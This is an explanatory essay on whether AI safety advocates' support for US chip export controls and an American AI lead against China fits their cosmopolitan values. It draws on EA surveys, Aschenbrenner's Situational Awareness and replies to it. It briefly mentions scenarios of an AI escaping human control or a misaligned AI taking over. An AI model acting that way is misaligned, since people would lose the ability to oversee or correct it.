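# AI Safety Advocates on China: Cosmopolitan Values and National-Security Hawkishness

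## Who the AI safety community is and what the dispute is about

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, policy staff and AI company employees whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. These risks range from an AI system escaping human control to someone engineering a pandemic with AI's help. Many in the community came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good and usually counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever they live. But since 2024, some of the most influential people from this community have argued that the United States must reach advanced AI before China does, and many safety advocates support the US rules that keep the best AI chips out of China. Critics think these positions are hard to reconcile with a concern for all of humanity,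 while supporters think they follow from that concern.

### Where the community came from

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the community back to the Extropians, a mailing list of techno-optimists active around 1995. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, was one of its most prominent members. He wanted to bring about the singularity, a runaway rise in machine intelligence, as fast as possible. By 2001 he was instead working on how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. The list's mood carried over, though with much more fear, to LessWrong, a web forum for rationalists, who try to think clearly and correct their biases. In the 2010s, LessWrong was the place for people who took AGI (AI that matches humans at most intellectual work) seriously.

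Effective altruism began separately, among philosophers in Oxford, and its first concern was extreme poverty. Over time many of its leading thinkers came to give more weight to people not yet born, and so to anything that could cause human extinction, since extinction would rule out all of those future lives. Rogue AI rose to the top of that list. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025 and is the largest funder of AI safety work, was sceptical at first. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, yet by 2016 AI risk was one of the funder's official areas. (Coefficient Giving also funds the journalism centre where Justen works, as he discloses.)

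After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the community grew well beyond these two roots. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, supported it, and they came to it as senior AI researchers rather than through philosophy. Not all effective altruists belong to the AI safety community, either. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets may have no view on AI. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare three areas of effective altruist work, which are AI safety, neglected tropical diseases and cultured meat.

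The overlap may also be shrinking. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The essay is one insider's impression, not a survey, but its worry bears directly on China because new recruits may never have worked through the moral arguments that brought the older ones in. One reader replied with a list of ways a mission can drift, including spending so long with policy people that you come to believe "beating China is the ultimate goal."

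*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community's forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions, treats its overlapping groups as a single community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. That fits how people get in. A computer science student, for example, joins a campus group, reads the same few books as everyone else, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company. It fits less well with how people argue once they are in, since they disagree even about what "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and find that it clashes with how the field's own researchers and organisations think and talk. Work on biased software would qualify, for example, but the people who do it mostly belong to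 a separate camp, "AI ethics", which focuses on the harms of present-day systems.

The sharpest internal quarrel that Justen describes is about Anthropic, the AI company that seven senior OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders on safety. Some in the community, especially around Yudkowsky, see it as another company building a technology that could destroy everything. Others, especially around Coefficient Giving, see it as a cautious developer that must be at the frontier to do useful safety research and pull its rivals towards better standards. A good part of the argument about China is the same disagreement applied to a country instead of a company.

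### Cosmopolitanism and what follows from it

Cosmopolitanism is the view that people count equally whatever their country. In arguments about AI and China, people often run it together with two other claims, so that three different things travel under one name:

- everyone's welfare counts equally;
- governments should cooperate;
- no country should seek a lead.

Only the claim about equal welfare is moral cosmopolitanism. The others are about what states should do, and a person needs further beliefs about the world to reach them.

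Philosophers have long distinguished moral from political cosmopolitanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) describes the first as a commitment to helping human beings as such and the second as a view about institutions. Very few political cosmopolitans want a world state. Kant, the most famous of them, proposed a voluntary league of states with no military power to coerce its members. Strict moral cosmopolitans, including Peter Singer, whose writing on poverty helped inspire effective altruism, hold that the duty to give aid is no stronger when the person in need is a compatriot. Moderate ones accept a duty to help people everywhere but think we owe something extra to compatriots.

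Strict cosmopolitanism still allows treating countries very differently. The ancient Stoics knew that nobody can help everyone in the same way, and they thought a person may help some people far more than others if that is the best available way to help humanity.

A hypothetical doctor in Nairobi values a life in Chengdu exactly as much as one in Chicago. She believes that whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will be able to hold on to power more or less for good. She also believes that American courts and elections would put some limit on that power and that nothing in China would. So she hopes the United States stays ahead, partly for the sake of the people in Chengdu. She may be badly wrong about American courts or about how the technology will develop, but a mistake about facts and politics would not mean that she cares less about Chinese people.

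Conversely, an American nationalist who cares only about Americans has good reason to want a treaty with China if they think a race will end with an AI killing everyone.

Someone who gives equal concern to all people can still favor an American lead, but not because it is American. They must also count the policy's harms to people in China, including hospitals and universities that cannot buy the chips they need, and show that the benefit to everyone is larger. A moderate cosmopolitan has less to prove, because that view already gives some extra weight to compatriots.

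### What makes someone a hawk

In this dispute, a hawk is someone who favours pressure on China and a secured American or allied lead in AI, on national-security grounds. The word describes a policy position and does not imply dislike of Chinese people. Hawkishness comes in degrees. A person can support chip controls and still hate the race framing, the habit of describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. Hawks' motives also differ considerably.

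Fear of authoritarian power is the one that safety advocates voice most openly. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, writes that people like him do want to win, because anyone who appreciates what superintelligence could do will be reluctant to let dictators have it. (Alexander is a rationalist blogger with a large following. A footnote adds that he is accepting the race framework only for the purposes of the post.)

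A different worry is that the race will be close, which in principle is a problem whoever is in front. Testing a powerful system and fixing its problems takes time. A developer with a year's lead can spend six months on that work and still be first, while one with a two-week lead will be tempted to skip it. So a person might want the leader to be far ahead purely to allow time for caution. This only justifies a lead if the leader would use it for safety, which is a large assumption about companies and governments under pressure.

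Another motive is plain national interest, the wish that one's own country be richer, safer and stronger than its rival. Most governments act on this motive most of the time, and it does not depend on any theory about superintelligence.

These motives can produce identical policies, but asking what would change someone's mind can help tell them apart. A mutual, verifiable slowdown would satisfy someone who fears a close race. It might not satisfy someone who fears authoritarian power, because they would want to know what happens when the slowdown ends. That person should also worry just as much if American democracy failed. A nationalist would want the lead in all of these cases.

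In practice, both coalitions and individuals have mixed motives. The essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* sorts supporters of chip controls into researchers who care only about dangers such as extinction, China hawks who regard the country as an enemy or an unethical state, and protectionists who want to help American business. Its author admits to being somewhere in the middle, wanting to reduce both existential risk and mass surveillance.

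Talk about beating China is a poor guide to which camp someone belongs to. Justen leaves "China hawks" off his list of AI tribes because nearly everyone in Washington invokes that goal, often to support opposite policies. Safety advocates and traditional security hawks want to beat China by denying it chips. The "Tech Right", the pro-industry camp around the Trump administration, wants to do so by selling chips abroad to spread American technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes AI companies invoking competition with China to win lighter regulation and military partnerships, and quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks on Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

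### Chips, compute and the October 2022 controls

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Developers link thousands of these chips together in data centres to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's answers improve. They need more chips to run the model for users afterwards. This computing power is called compute. Alexander argues that the quality of a model depends mainly on how much compute went into training it, because clever methods soon spread from one country to the other or are stolen. In 2025 he put the American advantage in compute at about ten times, and estimated that this gave the US a lead of one to two years. Compute also appeals to governments because a warehouse full of chips is much harder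 to move across a border than an algorithm, which can be sent by email.

Export controls forbid sales abroad or require a licence for them. The controls that the United States issued in October 2022 cover both advanced chips and the means of making them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a company needs a licence to send China any chip above a set level of performance, or a computer that contains one. The Bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, presumes that it will refuse most applications. The rules cut China off from Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). They also require licences for parts bound for Chinese supercomputers, for equipment bound for factories in China that make advanced chips, and for Americans who want to help those factories.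 They cover some chips made outside the United States as well. The chip requirement does not apply to "deemed exports", meaning the sharing of controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, so it did not by itself shut Chinese researchers out of American laboratories.

The official reasons for the export controls were military and political. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rules, officials cited Chinese weapons programmes, faster military decision-making and human rights abuses, including the surveillance of China's own citizens. They did not list the risk of an AI system escaping its developers' control. Safety advocates who fear authoritarian power will recognise some of the official reasons, but those who support the controls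 because they fear a close race are backing a policy that the government adopted for other reasons.

The export controls have also changed since, so supporting them has not always meant the same thing. Washington tightened them in October 2023. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened them and began to judge applications for Nvidia's more powerful H200 and similar chips case by case, under a policy that, according to the law firm Pillsbury, gives the US government a 25% fee. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The Bureau tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026, and its *News and Updates* describes a new rule against getting round them by renting American chips in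 data centres in third countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a high risk that chips will end up elsewhere.

### The question in dispute

People inside the community were objecting to hawkish language before most outsiders noticed it. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grew out of a complaint emailed to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose newsletter had covered the US-China contest in August 2023. The post argued that some ways of discussing the subject were dangerous because they encouraged people to think in terms of conflict. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) made a harsher charge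 from outside the community, accusing effective altruist think tanks of using their access to the Biden White House to push an anti-China agenda. A few months later, the essay series *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued at length for an American lead.

The disagreement is clearest over export controls on chips. Zilan Qian objects to calling these controls "AI safety". She describes American researchers who assumed that a colleague from China would want to help with their work on export controls, and she thinks that calling this work AI safety makes it harder to work with China on anything else. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* responds to her argument and accepts her anecdotes. American researchers reason that everyone is safer if fewer actors have powerful AI, and they forget to ask who those actors will be. But the essay maintains that the controls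 reduce the risk, and that one set of institutions can restrict chips while another talks to Chinese developers. It ranks doing both above controls alone, and controls alone above talks alone, by analogy with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The analogy is weak support for this ranking, although the essay can also point to some talks on safety practices that went well while the controls were in force.

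Others prioritize an international agreement. Pause AI, an activist group that Alexander treats as the most extreme in the field, asks for an international halt under a treaty that China would also sign. Some people who share the community's concerns are not convinced by the arguments for the controls. After the H200 decision, AlesZiegler, a forum member who is neither Chinese nor American, asked whether it was good or bad for humanity. AlesZiegler had read many respected people who called it very bad, but found that their arguments "just don't make sense."

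Given a concern for all of humanity, should safety advocates help the United States stay ahead of China, seek agreement with China, or try to do both at once? This is the right way to put the question because it leaves out whose side anyone is on.

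## What surveys show about the community's values and politics

Effective altruists lean strongly to the left, and on average they rate global poverty about as highly as AI risk. No published survey appears to ask AI safety researchers or leaders whether they support chip export controls, or what they would give up for an agreement with Beijing, so the share of safety advocates who are hawks is unknown. The closest is a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in the field, who picked US-China relations as one of the areas most in need of more resources.

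### Who answers the EA Survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders and charities, runs the EA Survey, which goes back to 2014. The newest wave, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents, about 40% fewer than the 3,567 in 2022.

The respondents to Rethink Priorities' survey of effective altruists are all volunteers. Nobody has a list of every effective altruist from which to draw a random sample, so the organization cannot check how closely its respondents resemble the movement. Its researchers suspect that less committed members are less likely to take part, and they point out that an energetic group leader can raise the number of responses from one city. Underrepresenting less committed members could distort the results considerably, because their priorities differ noticeably from those of the most involved.

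The survey is also an imperfect guide to the AI safety community. Many respondents work on other causes, and safety researchers who no longer call themselves effective altruists have little reason to fill it in.

In 2024, 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 32% elsewhere in Europe, and 20% in the rest of the world. For roughly two thirds of them, then, a race between the United States and China is a contest between two foreign countries, though a Dutch or British respondent may well prefer that an ally win.

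Very few respondents live in China. Low- and middle-income countries make up about 7% of the sample, and about half of that comes from Brazil, India, China and the Philippines combined, so at most about 70 respondents could live in China. We therefore cannot learn from the survey what Chinese effective altruists think about an American lead, and probably few participants in the movement's discussions of the subject would experience that lead from the Chinese side.

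### Left-leaning, with a drift towards the centre

In 2022, 76.6% of those who answered the question on politics placed themselves on the left (36.8%) or centre-left (39.8%), while 2.9% leaned right. By 2024, the left-leaning share had fallen to 70%, with 11.9% in the centre, 7.3% libertarian and 4.5% leaning right.

A reader of the 2024 results suspected that leftists had quit the movement after its recent scandals. Rethink Priorities checked this by tracking the people it could identify in both years. Of the 228 who called themselves left in 2022 and answered again in 2024, 154 still did and 61 had moved to the centre-left. People on the left were about as likely to be missing from the later data (77%) as those on the centre-left (73%) or in the centre (74%). It looks as though individuals changed their views, or at least the label they chose. But about three quarters of each group were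 missing in 2024, so those who remained may not be typical. The data also don't link the shift to AI or China.

A left-leaning movement need not be dovish on China. A Democratic administration imposed the October 2022 chip controls, and *Jacobin*, which accused effective altruists of pushing an anti-China agenda, is a socialist magazine. Both are to the left of the American centre, so a single left-right scale can't distinguish their positions on China. When another reader complained that the scale left out too much detail, the survey team agreed that finer questions would be interesting but said that space in the questionnaire was limited.

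One poll touches on military power, but only 17 people answered it, including its organiser. The organiser, an effective altruist who had written a political platform, posted the questionnaire about American politics on the EA Forum and got ten replies, then got six more by sharing it in a Twitter group chat. Asked whether to cut the defence budget, eight people (47%) emphatically said yes and five (29%) emphatically said no. The organiser was among those opposed to cuts.

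Even if these 17 respondents had been a random sample, true support for cuts could have been anywhere from about 23% to 72%. But they were whoever happened to see a forum post, plus some members of one group chat. The organiser had kept the word "politics" out of the headline to avoid attracting people with unusually strong political concerns, which was sensible but probably reduced the number of responses.

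The defence budget was one of only two questions that clearly split the group. The other was the federal minimum wage, where answers ranged from nothing to $15. This is consistent with the idea that people who agree about most of domestic politics can disagree about American power. But it doesn't measure views on China, because someone could want both fewer aircraft carriers and tighter chip controls, perhaps because they see the controls as a cheaper and more peaceful way to stay ahead.

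### Whether members care equally about people abroad

None of the EA Survey's reported questions on causes and moral ideas asks whether a stranger in another country matters as much as a compatriot. This omission is strange because the idea is central to the movement, though perhaps the answer seemed too obvious to ask about. The survey does include questions that can serve as proxies.

Support for work on global health and poverty is the best of these measures. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports 2024 ratings from roughly 1,850 people, who scored each cause on a five-point scale from giving it no resources to making it the top priority. About 70% put AI risks at or near the top, and about 70% did the same for global health and poverty. Thirty-five percent rated AI risks the top priority, and 30% gave global health and poverty that rating.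 In 2015, global health and poverty had been well ahead of every other cause.

An American who wants more money spent on fighting malaria in Malawi is willing to help foreigners, but may not weigh everyone equally. Suppose a dollar does a hundred times as much good in Malawi as in Ohio. A donor who cares ten times as much about a person in Ohio as about one in Malawi will still send the dollar to Malawi. We therefore can't distinguish this donor from a strict cosmopolitan by their support for global health. The two might disagree about China, where the stakes for Americans and for Chinese people could be of similar size. Sympathy for the very poor may also not extend to the citizens of a rival power.

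The most involved members give less priority to helping people in the near term. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked respondents how they would divide the movement's resources. Highly engaged people gave 29.6% to helping people in the near term and 38.9% to longtermist causes, which aim mainly to protect the far future and include preventing global catastrophes. Less engaged people gave 45.8% and 29.7%. Moving money from malaria to AI safety is not evidence for or against nationalism, because an AI catastrophe would kill people in poor countries as well as rich ones.

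Respondents' views on animals are more suggestive of concern for people in other countries. They gave about 24% of resources to near-term work on animals, and in 2022, 56% agreed that there was more than a 10% chance that ants have experiences such as pain. People who worry about ants probably also care about people in China, but this is an inference about character, and people are often inconsistent.

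Questions about moral theory are a limited guide to respondents' views on China. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, but they can disagree about whose interests count and how much. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, while 37% disagreed, and opinion was again split into two camps in 2024. Those who agreed could still favour either an American lead in AI or a treaty.

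The survey's one hint of concern about authoritarianism comes from 2020, when Rethink Priorities invited people to name causes missing from its list. It sorted 442 answers into 41 categories. Apart from a catch-all group, the most common themes were protecting democracy from authoritarianism and improving how institutions make decisions. So at least some effective altruists were worried about authoritarian power several years before the 2024 essays arguing for an American lead. But 2020 was an American election year, and some of these people were presumably thinking of a threat to democracy in the United States.

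### How alignment researchers differ

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), published two surveys in 2024 that separate alignment researchers from other effective altruists. About 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers took part, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes and could not be technical alignment researchers. The alignment researchers included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and about twenty other organisations.

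| Sample | Left-leaning or progressive | Right-leaning or conservative |
|---|---|---|
| EA Survey, 2022 | 77% | 2.9% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 70% | 4.5% |
| AE Studio, effective altruists | about 80% | 2 people |
| AE Studio, alignment researchers | about 55% | 4 people |

The two organisations used different political categories, so small differences between their results mean little. But the gap between AE Studio's two groups is large. Only four of the alignment researchers were conservatives, too few to explain the gap. The others who did not call themselves progressive held a wide range of views, and some wrote in their own labels.

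AE Studio also gave both groups a standard questionnaire on moral intuitions, which measures traditionalism (loyalty, respect for authority and attachment to social norms), compassion (empathy and care for the vulnerable) and liberty (individual freedom and resistance to government control). Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion than the alignment researchers, who scored higher on liberty.

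The traditionalism score is the closest these surveys come to measuring attachment to one's own group, but it is a weak proxy because a person can score low simply by caring little about authority or custom. The compassion score is limited in a different way, because a very compassionate person may still feel more for people nearby than for people far away.

The difference on liberty may matter more for views on China. A researcher who strongly values freedom from government control has good reason to fear a Chinese state with superintelligence. The same researcher has reason to dislike an American government that tells Nvidia where it may sell its chips or takes charge of AI development to win a race. So the finding could mean that more alignment researchers are hawks, or that more of them oppose export controls.

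More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Of the personality and moral scores AE Studio used to predict their answers, the liberty score was the most useful. AE Studio suggested finding out how researchers would react to a pause enforced by a government. That matters because any deal with China would need governments to enforce it.

AE Studio's most useful finding for this dispute is that people badly misjudge their own community's views. It asked respondents what they thought and then what they expected others to think. Effective altruists expected their peers to rate the promise of work on AI and other existential risks at 4.43 out of 5 on average. The actual average was 3.84, and global health and animal welfare were rated higher.

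Rethink Priorities objected that AI risk ranks near the top in its own larger samples, especially among the most involved members, and that calling a cause "promising" differs from saying it deserves more money, since a person can find every cause promising. Leaving out technical alignment researchers would presumably have lowered the score for AI as well. These are good reasons to doubt that effective altruists are as lukewarm about AI risk as AE Studio's survey suggests. They cast less doubt on the finding about guesses, because the same people answered both questions and still misjudged each other's views.

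This should make us suspicious of casual claims about how hawkish the community is. EA Forum contributors have written that a preference for an American lead is widespread among American effective altruists, and that the choice between dominance and negotiation is very divisive. Either claim could be right, but both are impressions from members of a community that misjudged its own views on a subject it discusses constantly.

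### What leaders and forum users have said about China and a pause

The February 2026 survey went to people attending that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. Fifty-nine respondents let the organisers publish their answers. Half of them put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25% or more.

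The organisers asked each person to choose, from a list of 14, up to three areas that most needed a significant increase in resources. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15%. This shows that leaders think the relationship with China is important and neglected, but not what they want done about it. "US-China relations" would naturally cover meetings between American and Chinese scientists, but a think-tank analyst who works on keeping chips out of China could also choose it.

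A second result is more relevant to the motives behind hawkishness. Asked about various dangers, 43 of the 59 safety leaders wanted more effort, or much more, to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more), the average was +0.78, compared with −0.14 for preventing takeover by a misaligned AI.

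Safety advocates most often give that fear as their reason for wanting America ahead. But the question did not name a country, and one respondent thought the danger of an authoritarian state was likely to come from "natsec", the national-security establishment. Someone with that worry might think a government-led race against China could create the problem.

There are other reasons for caution about the summit results. A critic on the EA Forum observed that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook, and had put essays about human takeover on the reading list. The organisers replied that many attendees probably answered before reading the essays, and that attendees' votes had helped make them prominent. The critic also thought the question was confusing because some people might have assumed a fixed budget, where spending more on one danger means spending less on another.

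Another commenter listed five schools of thought that he considered distinct from the summit's main outlook, including those around Yudkowsky's institute, Pause AI and Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. Pause AI wants a treaty that China would sign, while the commenter described the Anthropic group as more favourable to racing. Attendees' overall views on China could therefore differ greatly depending on which groups were well represented.

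Two informal polls are more relevant to the question of an international agreement. In August 2025, *polls on de accelerating ai* drew 39 votes on the EA Forum. Of these, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, and 21% wanted one if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached. Another 31% preferred other kinds of regulation, 5% were neutral and 5% wanted to speed up. About 60% therefore favoured some form of halt, but that is only 23 or 24 people, and the organiser warned that the sample could be badly biased. The LessWrong version, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, led its author to conclude that rationalists seem to prefer a global pause now or soon.

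A global pause would have to include China, so support for one suggests interest in cooperation, but we can't infer from it what supporters want in the meantime. One supporter might back strict chip controls until Beijing signs, believing they provide time or bargaining power, while another might oppose them because they could prevent an agreement.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of the wider AI research field, covering 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They placed a lot of trust in international organisations and little in militaries. The safety community has since recruited from this field, but most of the respondents were not safety researchers, and they answered before ChatGPT and the chip controls, when an AI race with China was a much more distant prospect.

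In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) was still proposing a survey that would ask AI experts in the United States and China what they think the risks are and which remedies look most promising. The paper predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority, but also raises the hope of some unexpected agreement between the two countries' experts. Such a survey would be a big improvement on forum polls, if only because it would include Chinese experts.

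A survey of the community would leave out many of the people who decide what safety organisations do in Washington. In the 2024 EA Survey, 12.8% of highly engaged respondents and 7.2% of the others named government and policy as their main career strategy. Only 3.8% of respondents, fewer than 80 people, were in Washington DC. A few policy staff and funders can have more effect on export controls than thousands of members elsewhere, and the average view of those members is a poor guide to what the staff believe.

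To find out whether hawkishness and cosmopolitan values conflict, researchers would have to ask the same people about both. They could ask how much more, if at all, a government should weigh its own citizens' lives than foreigners', whether respondents support the chip controls, and whether they would accept a verified treaty that ended the United States' lead. If hawks weighed foreigners' lives as heavily as doves did, their disagreement would mostly be about how AI and governments will behave. If hawks gave those lives noticeably less weight, the critics would have a much stronger case.

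## The published case for an American lead and the replies to it

No survey shows how many safety advocates want an American lead, but two of the most influential people to come out of the community have explained at length why they do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. That October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI and then bargain from strength. Both base their case on claims about the technology and about how governments will behave, almost all of which critics have attacked. Neither argues that American lives are worth more than Chinese ones.

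### Fast progress and a decisive weapon

Aschenbrenner noted in *Situational Awareness* that the compute behind the leading models was growing about threefold a year, and he estimated that better algorithms contributed another threefold gain. Together, these amount to roughly a tenfold gain each year and a ten-thousandfold gain in four years. He compared OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, partly because developers were turning chatbots into agents that could work on their own, and he thought it would plausibly bring AGI.

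After that, hundreds of millions of copies of the AI could do AI research. He thought they might fit ten years of algorithmic progress, a gain of about a hundred thousandfold at the old rate, into one year or less. This "intelligence explosion" is why he considers a small lead over China so important. A six-month lead ordinarily means slightly better models, but during an intelligence explosion it could be the difference between systems as able as people and systems far beyond them.

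Kannegieter (2024), writing for the national-security site Lawfare, objected that Aschenbrenner's date for AGI depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That was reasonable in August 2024, since a trend can always stop, but this one has continued so far. METR, which tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The intelligence explosion is a bolder prediction, and fast progress with human researchers in charge is only indirect evidence for it.

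In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in weapons technology in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people while killing between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because the leader would race through decades of military research. The leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces preemptively, using better sensors to find submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles.

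But the coalition had already deployed its better weapons, while a country with superintelligence would start with designs and still have to test them and build them in large numbers. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories too, and that hacking doesn't need factories. The point about hacking looks strong after April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack by itself. How quickly robots could build an army is much harder to judge from trends in AI models.

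Amodei is less sure about nuclear weapons, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the deterrent might hold but that the stakes are too high to rely on it. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that neither man uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough for complete world domination. Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty still depends on something close to it, because he argues that a country that cheated could turn a few months' head start into permanent supremacy. If a few months would not be decisive, a country would gain much less by cheating and a treaty would be easier to keep.

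### Stolen models and whether China was racing

In 2024 Aschenbrenner ranked Chinese models alongside those of second-tier American companies. He thought China could catch up by building more computing capacity and stealing what else it needed. China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He considered power a tighter limit than chips for the largest data centres.

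Theft worried him more. He wrote that someone could explain the key algorithms in an hour-long call, and that a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are just a file. In *Lock Down the Labs* he complained that AI companies treated security as an afterthought. If China copied an AI that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion and finish first by taking fewer precautions. On this view, building AI faster doesn't help the United States if China can steal the results.

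This is the easiest of his premises for opponents of racing to accept, because people who want a treaty with Beijing also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Since then, another kind of copying has become a concern. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train on them, a technique known as distillation. Better security for the weights won't stop distillation, because it relies on the answers that the companies sell.

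Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes that there was a race to begin with. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that the race to superintelligence began as a Western story, told when there was little sign that Beijing was taking part, and that telling it could start a real race. Aschenbrenner's own wording supports this argument. He often uses phrases such as "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", so he was asking Americans to speed up against a Chinese effort that he expected but had not yet seen.

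The fiction argument is harder to maintain now that Chinese labs speak openly of AGI and self-improving AI and are plainly trying to reach the frontier. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made superintelligence the company's stated goal and described self-improvement as a stage on the way to it. In March 2026, MiniMax, a Shanghai company, said its M2.7 model had taken part in its own development. Anthropic adds that executives at leading Chinese labs call a shortage of compute a main obstacle to better models.

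Ó hÉigeartaigh could reply that a self-fulfilling story would produce this result. It might, but so would Chinese engineers watching the technology improve and drawing the same conclusions as American ones. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek announced in 2023 that it was starting a lab to pursue AGI, a year before Aschenbrenner published, so at least one important Chinese effort did not start in response to him.

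The argument holds up better for the Chinese state. Anthropic itself says Beijing's "AI+" programme gives high priority to using AI across the economy and government. That fits a government seeking widespread use of AI at least as well as one running a crash programme for superintelligence, and a company's ambitions are weak evidence of a national plan. So American policymakers can no longer assume that nobody in China is competing, but they still have some chance of not provoking the crash programme that Aschenbrenner predicted.

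### A government project

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. *The Project*, a later chapter, describes an arrangement looser than nationalisation, in which the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought a private company could not keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what would amount to the most powerful weapon on earth. Officials would also have to make terrible decisions quickly, such as whether to go ahead when ambiguous safety tests make a three-month delay seem wise but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He did not trust start-ups to make that choice, and was not confident in the government either.

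Aschenbrenner says his main claim, that the project is coming whether people like it or not, is descriptive. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that describing the project this way helps to bring it about. The post relies on securitisation theory, from international relations, in which an issue becomes "securitised" when people accept it as a threat to survival and so accept measures they would normally reject. For example, nobody expects a country to bomb a neighbour's power station because its smoke drifts over the border and kills ten people a year, but if a missile kills five, bombing the launch site seems a real possibility.

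Deogin draws on 2023 research by Nathan Sears, who studied attempts to treat dangers such as nuclear weapons, climate change and the ozone hole as threats to all of humanity. These attempts tended to fail when the great powers came to see the danger as a matter of national survival. Countries accept mutual limits when they want to protect humanity, but look for an advantage when they want to protect themselves. Deogin counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and places him firmly on the national-security side.

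Counting words is a crude method, and the timing supports Aschenbrenner. Officials already saw AI as a security matter in October 2022, twenty months before he published, when Washington cited Chinese weapons programmes in restricting chip sales. But he did urge them to see superintelligence as *the* security matter, and Deogin is right that experts have influenced such judgements before. The physicist Edward Teller, one of the scientists to whom Aschenbrenner compares his own circle, helped persuade American officials of false claims about Soviet capabilities during the debate over missile defence.

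The successes Sears cites are also imperfect precedents for AI. The ozone treaty worked, but keeping the old refrigerants would not have given any country a military advantage. Biological weapons are a closer match, but the Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban and then ran a huge secret programme. Aschenbrenner fears this kind of cheating. The securitisation critique is therefore more persuasive about language than about treaties. Someone asking for better security at AI companies loses nothing by leaving out the phrase "the United States must win".

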